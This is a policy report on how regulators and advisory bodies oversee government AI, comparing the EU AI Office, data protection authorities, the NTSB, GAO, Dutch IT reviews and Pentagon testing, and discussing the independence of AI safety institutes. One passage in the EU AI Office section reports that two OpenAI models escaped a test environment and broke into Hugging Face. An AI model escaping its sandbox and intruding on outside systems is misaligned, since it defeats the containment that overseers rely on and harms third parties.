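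The EDPS's record under privacy law gives a better idea of what its powers can achieve. In 2021 it opened an investigation into the Commission's use of Microsoft 365. In March 2024 it found that the Commission had broken several rules, partly because the contract did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and why. It gave the Commission nine months to stop certain transfers of data outside Europe. The Commission challenged the decision in court but also changed its contract and practices in response. In July 2025, four years after opening the investigation, the EDPS declared that the breaches had ended.

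Lawmakers can still overrule the regulator. In January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data on people with no established link to crime. Within six months the EU had changed Europol's founding law so that the agency could keep much of the data. But it had to do this openly, by passing a law.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, does the work of a safety institute on general-purpose models and enforces the law against their providers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

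The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, compares them with the cooperative approach before August. He explains that the office now expects providers to have their documents ready, and that it put extra questions to those whose models pose "systemic risk". The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser. Requests for information come at the start of an investigation, so they do not yet show whether the office can force a company to change a model.

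The office also has few people for the technical work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A power to demand information is also of little use when the regulator doesn't know that an incident has happened. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

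The AI Office has almost no authority over government deployments. The amended Act gives it sole supervision of systems built by the same company as the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, but this covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group of companies. If a ministry uses OpenAI's assistant, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a national regulator supervises the ministry. The EDPS still supervises the EU institutions' systems, according to the Official Journal of the European Union.

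This division could slow a case in which the cause of a fault is uncertain. Suppose the national regulator thinks a flaw in the company's product caused a ministry's wrongful decisions. It can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. If the office investigates and needs access to the ministry's data or system, the national regulator must help. Meanwhile, the regulator could order the ministry to stop using the product if the ministry had itself broken the rules.

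### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Until the high-risk rules apply, European regulators depend largely on data protection law when they examine AI in public bodies. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what regulators can achieve with this law and how late they can act. For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious errors and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. Many went into debt or lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

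As part of the process, a computer model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The regulator found this unlawful and discriminatory, because the office could have assessed the risk without such data. It also found that the office had unlawfully used nationality when searching for organised fraud. In May 2018 the office still held records of second nationalities for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted in January 2014.

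The regulator announced a fine of €2.75 million in December 2021, almost eight years after the office should have deleted the records. The office had stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018, 21 months before the regulator's finding and more than three years before the fine. In April 2022 the regulator fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of about 270,000 people suspected of fraud, which the authority had used from 2013 to 2020.

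The fines were small compared with the harm. The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, so €2.75 million would have compensated about 92 families. The findings mattered more than the money because they gave parents and members of parliament official confirmation of discrimination that the tax authority could not easily dismiss. But journalists, lawyers and a few persistent politicians had exposed much of the scandal before the regulator reported.

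The regulator's remit also limited what it could correct. It could rule on the use of nationality, but not on the size of the repayments, which resulted from benefits law and the tax authority's harsh interpretation of it. If the model had selected parents by income or family size instead, it might have complied with privacy rules and still led officials to demand ruinous sums from innocent people.

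The AI Act would have given a regulator earlier opportunities to intervene. The tax authority would have had to name the groups at risk, notify the regulator before first use and register the model. But if the tax authority had not considered nationality a problem, it might have left it out of its assessment, and the regulator would have had to read the form closely to notice the omission. The Act also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documents do not settle whether the system discriminates, these bodies can ask that authority to organise a technical test. An AI safety institute could carry out the test for a regulator that lacked the staff.

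### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis. It allows the science ministry to operate an institute to analyse AI risks, develop methods and standards for evaluating safety, and work with other countries. The institute had already opened in November 2024 inside a state research centre. The legal basis makes the institute harder to abolish quietly, but the power to give orders belongs to the ministry, which can investigate suspected breaches and require an operator to stop or correct them.

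The Act's list of "high-impact" AI includes systems that public bodies use for decisions affecting citizens, such as whether someone qualifies for a public service. The benefits agent would probably count as high-impact. But most duties apply to businesses and public bodies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so many of them may not apply to a ministry that only uses a system it bought to make its own decisions.

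The rules on impact assessment are also mild. Operators should try to assess how a high-impact system affects people's rights, and public bodies should give preference to products that have been assessed this way, but a benefits agency could legally buy another product. The highest fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Apart from the intelligence service's security review, a Korean agency therefore faces less outside pressure over its AI than the Act's broad list suggests. Systems used only for defence or national security can be exempt.

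### Overlapping regulators in Britain

Britain has no general AI law, and its regulators apply older statutes to public bodies. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, calls the resulting law "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harm AI can do, but no body coordinates them, and people can end up without redress. The committee's examples include tools that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

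If an AI agent stopped a British claimant's payment, several bodies could act, but each could do its job properly without anyone discovering the 60 per cent error rate. The Information Commissioner could examine the use of personal data. The Equality and Human Rights Commission could look into discrimination, but equality law does not protect people with irregular hours as such. An ombudsman could consider poor administration if the claimant's MP passed on the complaint. A tribunal could restore the payment, but it would normally see one claim at a time.

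The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Parliament would ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to risk, with strong sanctions for companies and organisations whose AI damages human rights. The committee also objects that technology companies can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often know less about the risks and have fewer resources to prevent them. It wants whoever is best placed to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. The supplier would usually be responsible for a flaw hidden in a purchased model, while the department would be responsible for a decision to stop someone's payment before a caseworker has looked at the file.

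## Why some bodies without binding powers are followed

Regulators such as the European Data Protection Supervisor can order a public body to change a system. Some older institutions can only recommend changes, yet public bodies say they adopt most of those recommendations. The four discussed here review transport safety, public spending, government IT projects and new weapons. Each has a stronger position than an office that gives advice on request, because a law makes somebody answer its advice or wait for it. No such law applied to the advice that Australian officials received about the Robodebt welfare scheme, and they went ahead with an unlawful system.

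### Crash investigators who cannot make rules

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States, from plane crashes to pipeline explosions. It cannot write safety rules, ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Those powers belong mostly to the Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* gives the Secretary 90 days to answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in writing. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and must give a timetable for any adoption and reasons for any refusal. Anyone can look up the recommendations in a public database. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the board monitors each one until it closes the file,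 usually after several years.

The NTSB also rates responses to its recommendations, using labels defined in its *Status Explanation*. One label is for recipients who do more than the board asked. If the FAA promises a rule and then drops it, the board can mark the response unacceptable, and journalists, members of Congress and the families of people who died can see that label.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts the acceptance rate at 80.5 per cent for 1988 and 82.2 per cent for 2008, with no year between them above 82.5. Separate yearly results would probably vary more, so these look like running totals, which one bad year would barely change. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* gives a less favourable count for the FAA alone. Since 2000 the board has sent the FAA 1,396 recommendations. It closed nearly a quarter of them as unacceptable or replaced them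 after a later crash, and 187 are still open. If all 187 date from the same period, at most about 62 per cent of the recommendations have led to action that satisfied the board.

Some refusals to follow the US National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations have lasted for decades. After two trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the board began calling for technology that stops a train automatically when its driver misses a signal. Railways objected to the cost. Congress required the technology on many main lines in October 2008, weeks after a driver who had been texting ran a red signal near Los Angeles and 25 people died. The railways finished installing it in December 2020. The board had publicly called for the technology for almost 40 years, but it took another disaster and a statute to put it into effect.

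Refusing a recommendation can also be reasonable. The FAA has long declined to require separate seats for children under two, who may sit on a parent's lap. It argues that some families would drive to avoid buying another ticket, and that driving is more dangerous. The NTSB disagrees, but outsiders can check the FAA's argument against accident figures. If the NTSB's recommendations were binding, the FAA would have had to require the seats even if its argument was correct.

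### Auditors who check back

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, cannot make an agency change anything. But when an agency receives a GAO recommendation, its head has 180 days to tell GAO and the relevant committees of Congress what the agency has done or plans to do. GAO's auditors then look for evidence of the change, because a promise does not count as implementation, and publish the status of each recommendation on GAO's website.

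By January 2026, agencies had implemented 77 per cent of the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier, according to Legis1 (2026). Five years is a fair period for a reform that needs a new budget or law, but much too long for most AI systems. If the benefits agency waited two years before having caseworkers confirm its AI agent's suspensions, the recommendation would still count as implemented, although the agent, at 280 mistakes a month, would by then have wrongly stopped 6,720 payments.

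Even with this average, an agency can neglect the most urgent advice. Legis1 reports that NASA made no progress in a year on four recommendations that GAO had prioritized, some of them about cybersecurity.

GAO also keeps a separate count of recommendations about overlapping federal programmes, including those addressed to Congress. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) reports that agencies and Congress had fully or partly addressed 1,662 of 2,148, again 77 per cent, and had fully addressed 72 per cent. Congress can be slow to act even on its own auditor's advice. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) lists 11 recommendations that Congress had fully addressed in the past year, one of which dated from January 2008.

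### Dutch ministers who must persuade the cabinet

The Adviescollege ICT-toetsing (AcICT), the Dutch advisory council on government IT, resembles an AI institute more closely because it often reviews a system before anyone uses it. The *Wet Adviescollege ICT-toetsing* (Staatsblad, 2024) requires ministries and many other public bodies to request a review before starting a project with IT components costing at least €5 million. The council chooses which projects to examine. It publishes its advice within two weeks of delivering it, and the responsible minister must send it to both houses of parliament within four weeks of receiving it.

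A minister who does not follow the advice must give parliament reasons, and the cabinet has to agree. This is a stricter form of "comply or explain", because the minister has to convince colleagues whose departments may gain nothing from the project. Accepting the advice is much easier, especially if the minister doesn't have to specify what will change.

Adviescollege ICT-toetsing received 42 requests and completed 20 reviews in 2025, according to its *Jaarrapportage 2025* (2026). Ministers sent nearly all their replies on time, although the education minister, Moes (2025), wrote to parliament that one would be late. Ministers accepted the great majority of the advice and openly refused it only once, over the rebuilding of Digipoort, a system that businesses use to send data to the government. But their replies often did not explain how or when they would act.

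The interior ministry, which coordinates government IT, has the same difficulty. It admitted in a letter to parliament that it could not tell whether or how other ministries carried out the advice they accepted (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). It planned to examine whether they should have to report this.

The problem is older than the 2024 law. The council's predecessor was a temporary review bureau set up in 2015. An outside evaluation, the Toezichtsraad Bureau ICT-Toetsing's *Eindrapport*, found that ministers adopted about 65 per cent of the bureau's recommendations, judging by their written replies. The evaluators thought follow-up was worse in practice and noted that the bureau did not normally check it. When members of parliament asked for an overview of all 43 reviews from 2015 to 2018, Knops (2019), the responsible state secretary, sent one based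 on the ministries' own reports.

The evaluators also suggested letting the bureau comment publicly on ministers' replies. The 2024 law gives the council this right, which it used once in 2025, over a digital health records project. Commenting publicly is a modest way to challenge a vague promise, but it still depends on members of parliament to press the minister.

Non-binding advice has stopped some Dutch projects. Bureau ICT-toetsing's *Jaarrapportage 2016-2017* records that ministers promised to follow the advice in eight reviews from 2017 and part of it in four. They ended one project because of a review and had not yet responded to one review. The bureau later judged that a project at the food safety authority had to stop, and the ministry ended it. By then the project had run for five years and cost €65 million, so an earlier review would have been more useful.

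It is less clear that the advice has improved Dutch government IT as a whole. The Adviescollege ICT-toetsing observed in an earlier annual report that most ministries wanted to follow its advice and worked to do so, but that similar problems kept returning. Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Aanbieding Rapportage grote ICT-activiteiten 2025* (2026) reports that large projects still regularly run late and over budget. The projects might have done worse without the reviews. The government now also wants firmer checks inside ministries. According to Aerdts' *Jaarrapportage Adviescollege ICT-toetsing 2025* (2026), a ministry's head of IT should give a clear "no go" when a project has no funding for maintenance.

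### A weapons report that production must wait for

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) assesses whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after several embarrassing failures and deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an article by the watchdog group POGO.

The director cannot veto a weapon, but for major programmes the law bars the Pentagon from deciding to begin full production until the defence committees in Congress have the director's report. Before that decision, the manufacturer makes a small number of weapons, partly so that troops have real ones to test. The director approves the test plan and, after the tests, reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable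 for combat.

Even a damning report meets this condition. The Secretary can read that a weapon fails half its missions and still order thousands, but Congress will have the same report when it votes on the funding. The office's influence comes mainly from its control over the evidence.

The condition also leaves a gap before full production. Problems with a simulator delayed tests of the F-35 fighter, and the Pentagon did not approve full production until March 2024, more than four years later than planned. By then the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft under the rules for early production. A benefits agency could use the same gap by calling a national launch a "pilot". A similar rule for AI would therefore need to limit how many people an agency may include in a pilot before the report arrives.

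DOT&E has no official adoption rate like the NTSB's, so its recent history is better evidence of its capacity than of how often the Pentagon follows its advice. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop duties that no statute required and to cut its staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. Hegseth expected the changes to save $300 million a year. By January 2026 the office had 45 authorised posts, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

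The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes were cancelled or merged. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or weapons they knew too little about, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. This is evidence of weaker checking, though GAO did not link the cuts to any particular weapon's failure.

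Staff also worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route. The office had received $10.6 million in 2024 to extend its oversight to programmes that use this route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require this oversight explicitly.

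Hegseth could not remove the legal duty to wait for a report, but he could reduce the number of people who prepare it. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led the office during Donald Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do all the required work. A report can therefore meet the legal requirement even if its writers lacked the time to find the faults.

### Robodebt and advice that stayed private

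Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated calculation, which involved no AI, to reclaim welfare payments. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights, although entitlement depended on what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging her income over the year made it appear that she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The government could then demand repayment unless she proved otherwise, sometimes with years-old payslips. It wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

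The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging people's income might not be consistent with the law. An early briefing to the minister said the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal to cabinet said it would not. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had also found it unlawful and a claimant had taken her case to the Federal Court.

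The lawyers had the right expertise and gave their first warning early enough. But their advice was private, and officials could set it aside without giving reasons to anyone outside. Officials could also leave unwelcome advice in draft, and the lawyers had no way to raise the matter with cabinet or parliament. Under a rule like the Dutch one, the minister would have needed the cabinet's agreement to reject the 2014 advice, so the other ministers would at least have known about it.

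Publicity alone did not stop Australia's Robodebt scheme. Newspapers were reporting false debts by the end of 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman published an investigation in April 2017. The Ombudsman recommended clearer letters and better help for claimants, among other things, and the departments accepted the recommendations. But the Ombudsman did not rule on whether calculating debts by averaging income was lawful, and the Royal Commission found that the departments had misled the office. The unlawful calculation continued for more than two years after the Ombudsman's report.

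Some claimants won binding decisions. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it did not change its method for everybody else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants and their lawyers could not easily use them.

The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty for department heads to help the Ombudsman's investigations. It also wanted the government to consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical workings and their fairness. An AI institute could supply much of that body's expertise.

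Robodebt is also an unusually visible failure. Government lawyers may stop many unlawful proposals every year without anyone outside government hearing of it, so the case shows how sound private advice can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### What a high adoption rate can hide

An adoption rate depends heavily on what the reviewer asks for. Suppose a reviewer makes 80 recommendations that are easy to follow and 20 difficult ones that would cost an agency money or delay its plans. The agency adopts 95 per cent of the easy ones and 25 per cent of the difficult ones. Its overall rate is 81 per cent, close to the NTSB's figure, even though it has refused three-quarters of the difficult recommendations. If the reviewer then stops making half of the difficult recommendations, the rate rises to about 87 per cent, although the agency adopts slightly fewer recommendations than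 before.

Dropping a recommendation can also improve the advice. GAO shows agencies its draft reports before publication, and an agency may point out that a proposal is unworkable or rests on a mistake. Dropping that proposal also raises the share of GAO's recommendations that agencies adopt. Someone who sees only the final report can't tell whether GAO fixed a mistake or gave in to pressure.

The NTSB is also followed partly because it usually gives its advice after an accident, when the harm is obvious and few officials want to defend the old procedure. Airlines also want passengers to believe that flying is safe. An institute reviewing the benefits agent before launch would be asking a minister to give up announced savings to prevent mistakes that have not happened yet. The Dutch reviews are a closer comparison, but the evidence that their advice was adopted is mostly ministers' promises.

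The adoption rates published by the NTSB and GAO make it implausible that agencies generally ignore advisers who cannot give orders. A separate rate for recommendations that agencies initially opposed would be a much better test of whether an AI institute could change the benefits agent. A reviewer could publish that rate if it kept a dated record of each agency's plans and first reactions.

### Conditions an AI institute could copy

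The NTSB, GAO and the Dutch council all send their advice to a named official who must answer by a deadline, and outsiders can usually read both the advice and the answer. Parliament can also put pressure on the official by holding hearings, changing the law or cutting a budget. An AI institute cannot impose a duty to answer its advice, so ministers or parliament would need to create one. The announced plan for Australia's AI Review Committee includes no such duty.

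Following up on recommendations needs less formal authority. An institute could keep a public list of its recommendations and, like the NTSB, decide for itself when to close each one. Ministers would have to let it publish, and agencies would have to give it evidence. The recommendations would also have to be specific enough to check. An agency could easily accept a recommendation to "strengthen human oversight", but the institute would find it almost impossible to check whether the agency had done so. It could much more easily check whether a caseworker confirms every decision to suspend payments to a claimant with irregular hours before the payments stop.

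Suppose the institute made that recommendation and the benefits agency had 28 days to reply. If the agency accepted "in principle" without a date, the institute could mark the reply as inadequate and tell the responsible parliamentary committee. If the agency refused, the minister would have to win the cabinet's agreement and publish the reasons. A further protection, based on the Pentagon's rule, would be to delay the launch until the institute had reported and the agency had replied. Otherwise the agent could wrongly suspend hundreds of payments before the agency replied.

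The institute would have to treat a closed recommendation as less final than the NTSB does, because a supplier's next update could undo a repair. It could reopen the recommendation if the error rate rose again.

Secrecy would limit the method in defence and policing. Two of the Dutch council's reviews in 2025 were confidential, so the public could not follow the ministers' replies. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could receive the advice and the replies instead, although it would hear from fewer outside critics.

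An institute would find it harder to copy the reputation that the NTSB and GAO have built over decades, or the public attention that follows a plane crash. It would also need enough staff. The Dutch council had 22.5 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025 and spent about €5.7 million. That is about €280,000 per review, counting all its spending, including training. Australia's AI Safety Institute has a smaller budget and also tests companies' models, so it could probably review only a few government systems a year in similar depth.

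## Independence from the government under review

The US Government Accountability Office and National Transportation Safety Board can criticise a department without asking it for money or for permission to publish. Most AI safety institutes, however, are part of a ministry. If they reviewed government AI systems, they would be judging the work of colleagues, and sometimes of their own minister.

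A reviewer can be independent of the agency it examines and still depend on the government that both belong to. CISA, for example, does not answer to the departments it orders to fix software flaws, but it is part of the same executive branch, and the president can propose cutting its staff. This dependence may not matter when the issue is a software flaw, but it does when the cabinet has already budgeted for the savings from an AI agent that handles benefits.

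### The parts of independence

A reviewer's independence depends on its legal basis, its budget, its freedom to publish, whom it reports to, and how its head is appointed and removed. A government can weaken any one of these without changing the others.

An institute's legal footing is the rule that creates it and sets its duties. If a minister set up an institute by announcement, a later minister can rename it, change its work or close it by another announcement. A statute makes such changes slower and more public, but it may protect little more than the institute's existence. South Korea's institute, for example, has a legal basis but remains under the science ministry.

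The rules on appointment and removal determine how much a director risks by reporting bad news. A director whom the government can dismiss without notice has a reason to soften a finding even if nobody asks for it, and outsiders will rarely be able to detect this. A government can also leave the post empty, or fill it with an acting head who hopes to get the job permanently.

A government that controls a reviewer's budget can use it to punish the reviewer or leave it too small for its duties. The Pentagon's test office, for example, lost most of its staff but still had to report on new weapons. An institute could instead charge agencies for reviews, but if agencies could choose another reviewer, the institute would have a reason not to annoy them.

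Freedom to publish means the reviewer decides when to release a finding and how to word it. Without this freedom, a government can ignore a warning and later deny receiving it, or release only the favourable results. The reviewer may still have to remove personal data or details that would help an attacker, but it should decide which material falls under these exceptions.

The official a reviewer reports to assigns its tasks and hears its results first. That official may also be responsible for promoting AI, as in Britain's Cabinet Office. An office with both roles can quickly weigh a launch against an objection, but outsiders may never learn that anyone objected.

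### Control and money at the US centre

The US centre is weak in all five respects. It has no statute of its own. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days of getting it, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The Associated Press did not link either departure to a test result, so the departures show how little protection a director has, but not that anyone punished a director for a finding.

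White House officials also gained influence over the centre around April, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two of them to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. That month the president also named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. The centre's staff could now get requests from at least four senior officials.

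Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal, which makes it harder to check than a published transfer of powers. If Kratsios asked the testers to drop a question, they might not know whether he had the authority to do so, and Congress would have no written rule to compare with what happened. Critics quoted in the same report fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry.

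The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. This would pay for about thirty reviews of government systems a year if each cost as much as a review by the Dutch council on government IT and the centre did nothing else.

Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, though there was no sign of extra money by November. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. The argument has some force for reviews of government systems, because a benefits agency would find it harder to withhold test results from the White House than from a small office in another department. But this advantage disappears if the president has personally promised the system, because the testers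 would then report to the people with the most to lose from a bad result.

### The halt to publication and the unpublished framework

In June 2026 Cairncross was one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, noting that the reported halt closely followed a presidential order on advanced AI (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In an accompanying statement, his office argued that the ability to evaluate frontier models would become more critical as industries adopted AI. Other members of Congress asked about the halt in August, but the centre had not resumed publication by November.

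The centre has sound reasons to withhold some results. An exact account of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards would help criminals do the same. But the centre could leave out the method and still report that the safeguards failed. The Associated Press compares the centre with the American road safety regulator, which crash-tests cars and shares the data with the public.

The halt could also affect government deployments. The centre could still give its results to the General Services Administration privately, under its agreement to help evaluate models for USAi, but members of Congress could not compare those results with the models that agencies went on to use.

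The order Budd mentioned dates from 2 June. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, and tells national security agencies to write a framework for evaluating the risks. Sharing is voluntary, and an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The US centre has a role in the tests.

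The White House finished the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) had already reported in early August that many details of the process were confidential. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued to obtain the documents. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes the group's concern that the framework could hide manipulation and corruption. The group has not proved this, but outsiders cannot rule it out while the rules stay secret.

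In September the government reached an agreement with the group over the documents. But Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Cairncross also helps manage the testers and helped stop their publications.

The framework is for companies' models. If a government similarly kept secret its rules for reviewing departments' systems, a benefits agency might know the highest error rate the rules allowed, while claimants would not know that a limit existed.

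### Bills to put the centre into law

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in statute and name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the present amount. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew that amendment too.

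After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, was in committee in late August. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee session on it in September and new rules on keeping models contained.

In November, members of both parties formed a group to write AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). The technology coalition Chamber of Progress wanted the next Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Democrats take the majority in January, when any bill that has not become law lapses and must be reintroduced.

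A statute would prevent a Commerce Secretary from closing the centre by memorandum. Roll Call's account of the committee's bill mentions no protection against dismissal for the director and no right to publish. Without these, even with a statute, the centre could lose its director within days or be ordered to keep its findings secret.

### The interruption of British testing

A foreign government can also cut off the evidence a reviewer relies on. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute before release. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted an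 American review first.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The report came 17 days after the press first reported the request, which may have lasted longer than that. Since the companies supply their models voluntarily, ministers could only ask Washington to reconsider. British access had already been incomplete. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

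The interruption probably did little direct harm to reviews of British departments' systems, which mostly use models already on sale. Such an interruption would matter more if departments needed the institute's clearance before switching to a new model. If the tests took six weeks and the institute got the model four weeks before release, a department would wait two weeks after release for clearance. Without early access, it would wait six weeks, and ministers would come under pressure to waive the tests.

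### A vote in Congress on the riskiest systems

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, proposes taking some decisions about government AI away from the executive. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* notes that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they have their own values, must obey the law and can go to prison for breaking it. But a government could build AI systems that obey every instruction, and one such system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. LawAI argues that the design of such a system would matter at least as much as the choice of a department head, which the Senate already votes on.

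Congress could set rules for these systems in advance, and LawAI supports some firm ones. But nobody can foresee every choice developers will make, and a clever system could exploit gaps in the rules. Judging claims about a particular system is much easier.

Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases" and ban AI in them by default. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military operations inside the country. To use a system for one of these purposes, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its permitted users and uses, and the test results. After negotiations between the two, Congress would vote on an ordinary law that allowed only that deployment. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

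LawAI gives the example of a system that combines camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications to find unreported crimes. It could catch many criminals, but a government could also use it only against its opponents. Congress might limit who could operate the system, require regular reports and make the approval expire after a set time.

This procedure would probably not cover the benefits agent, because the list of candidates does not include welfare decisions. But LawAI refers to functions that can deprive people of "life, liberty, and property", and American courts have treated welfare payments as a form of property since 1970. Congress could therefore justify adding benefits to the list, though it would then have many more systems to consider.

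One objection is that Congress may act too slowly. It passed fewer than 300 laws in 2023 and 2024 combined, while a supplier may update a model every month. LawAI's proposal would approve some categories in advance, including narrow AI systems, testing and development, and listed changes such as security fixes. This would cover routine updates, but the proposal has no separate procedure for emergencies. During a fast-moving attack, officials might have to choose between breaking the ban and waiting for Congress to vote.

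Secrecy makes the vote harder because the description of an intelligence system may have to stay secret, while a law's text is normally public. LawAI proposes a new research office for Congress, with security-cleared staff and secure computers for examining classified proposals. Most members would still have to trust the few colleagues who had seen the details, as they already do with much of the intelligence budget.

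The proposal must also comply with the separation of powers. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot let one chamber veto an executive decision. LawAI's proposal avoids this problem by relying on ordinary laws, which need the approval of both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A president might still argue that Congress cannot dictate how a commander uses the armed forces. LawAI replies that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and even their daily rations.

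LawAI also thinks Congress would be unwise to depend on the US centre or USAi for information, because both belong to the executive. The research office it proposes would have separate staff for the majority and the minority, plus some shared staff, so that each party would have experts it trusted. LawAI accepts that Congress is gridlocked and unpopular, but thinks letting the executive approve its own systems is more dangerous. A parliamentary vote would be a weaker check in Britain or Australia, where the government normally controls the lower house.

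### Inspectors general, fixed terms and reporting to parliament

Some existing reviewers have much better protection than the US centre, though few of them can stop a system.

| Reviewer | Appointment of the head | Removal of the head | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Executive | Executive, at any time | No |
| Inspector general of a US department | President, with Senate approval | President, after 30 days' notice to Congress | No |
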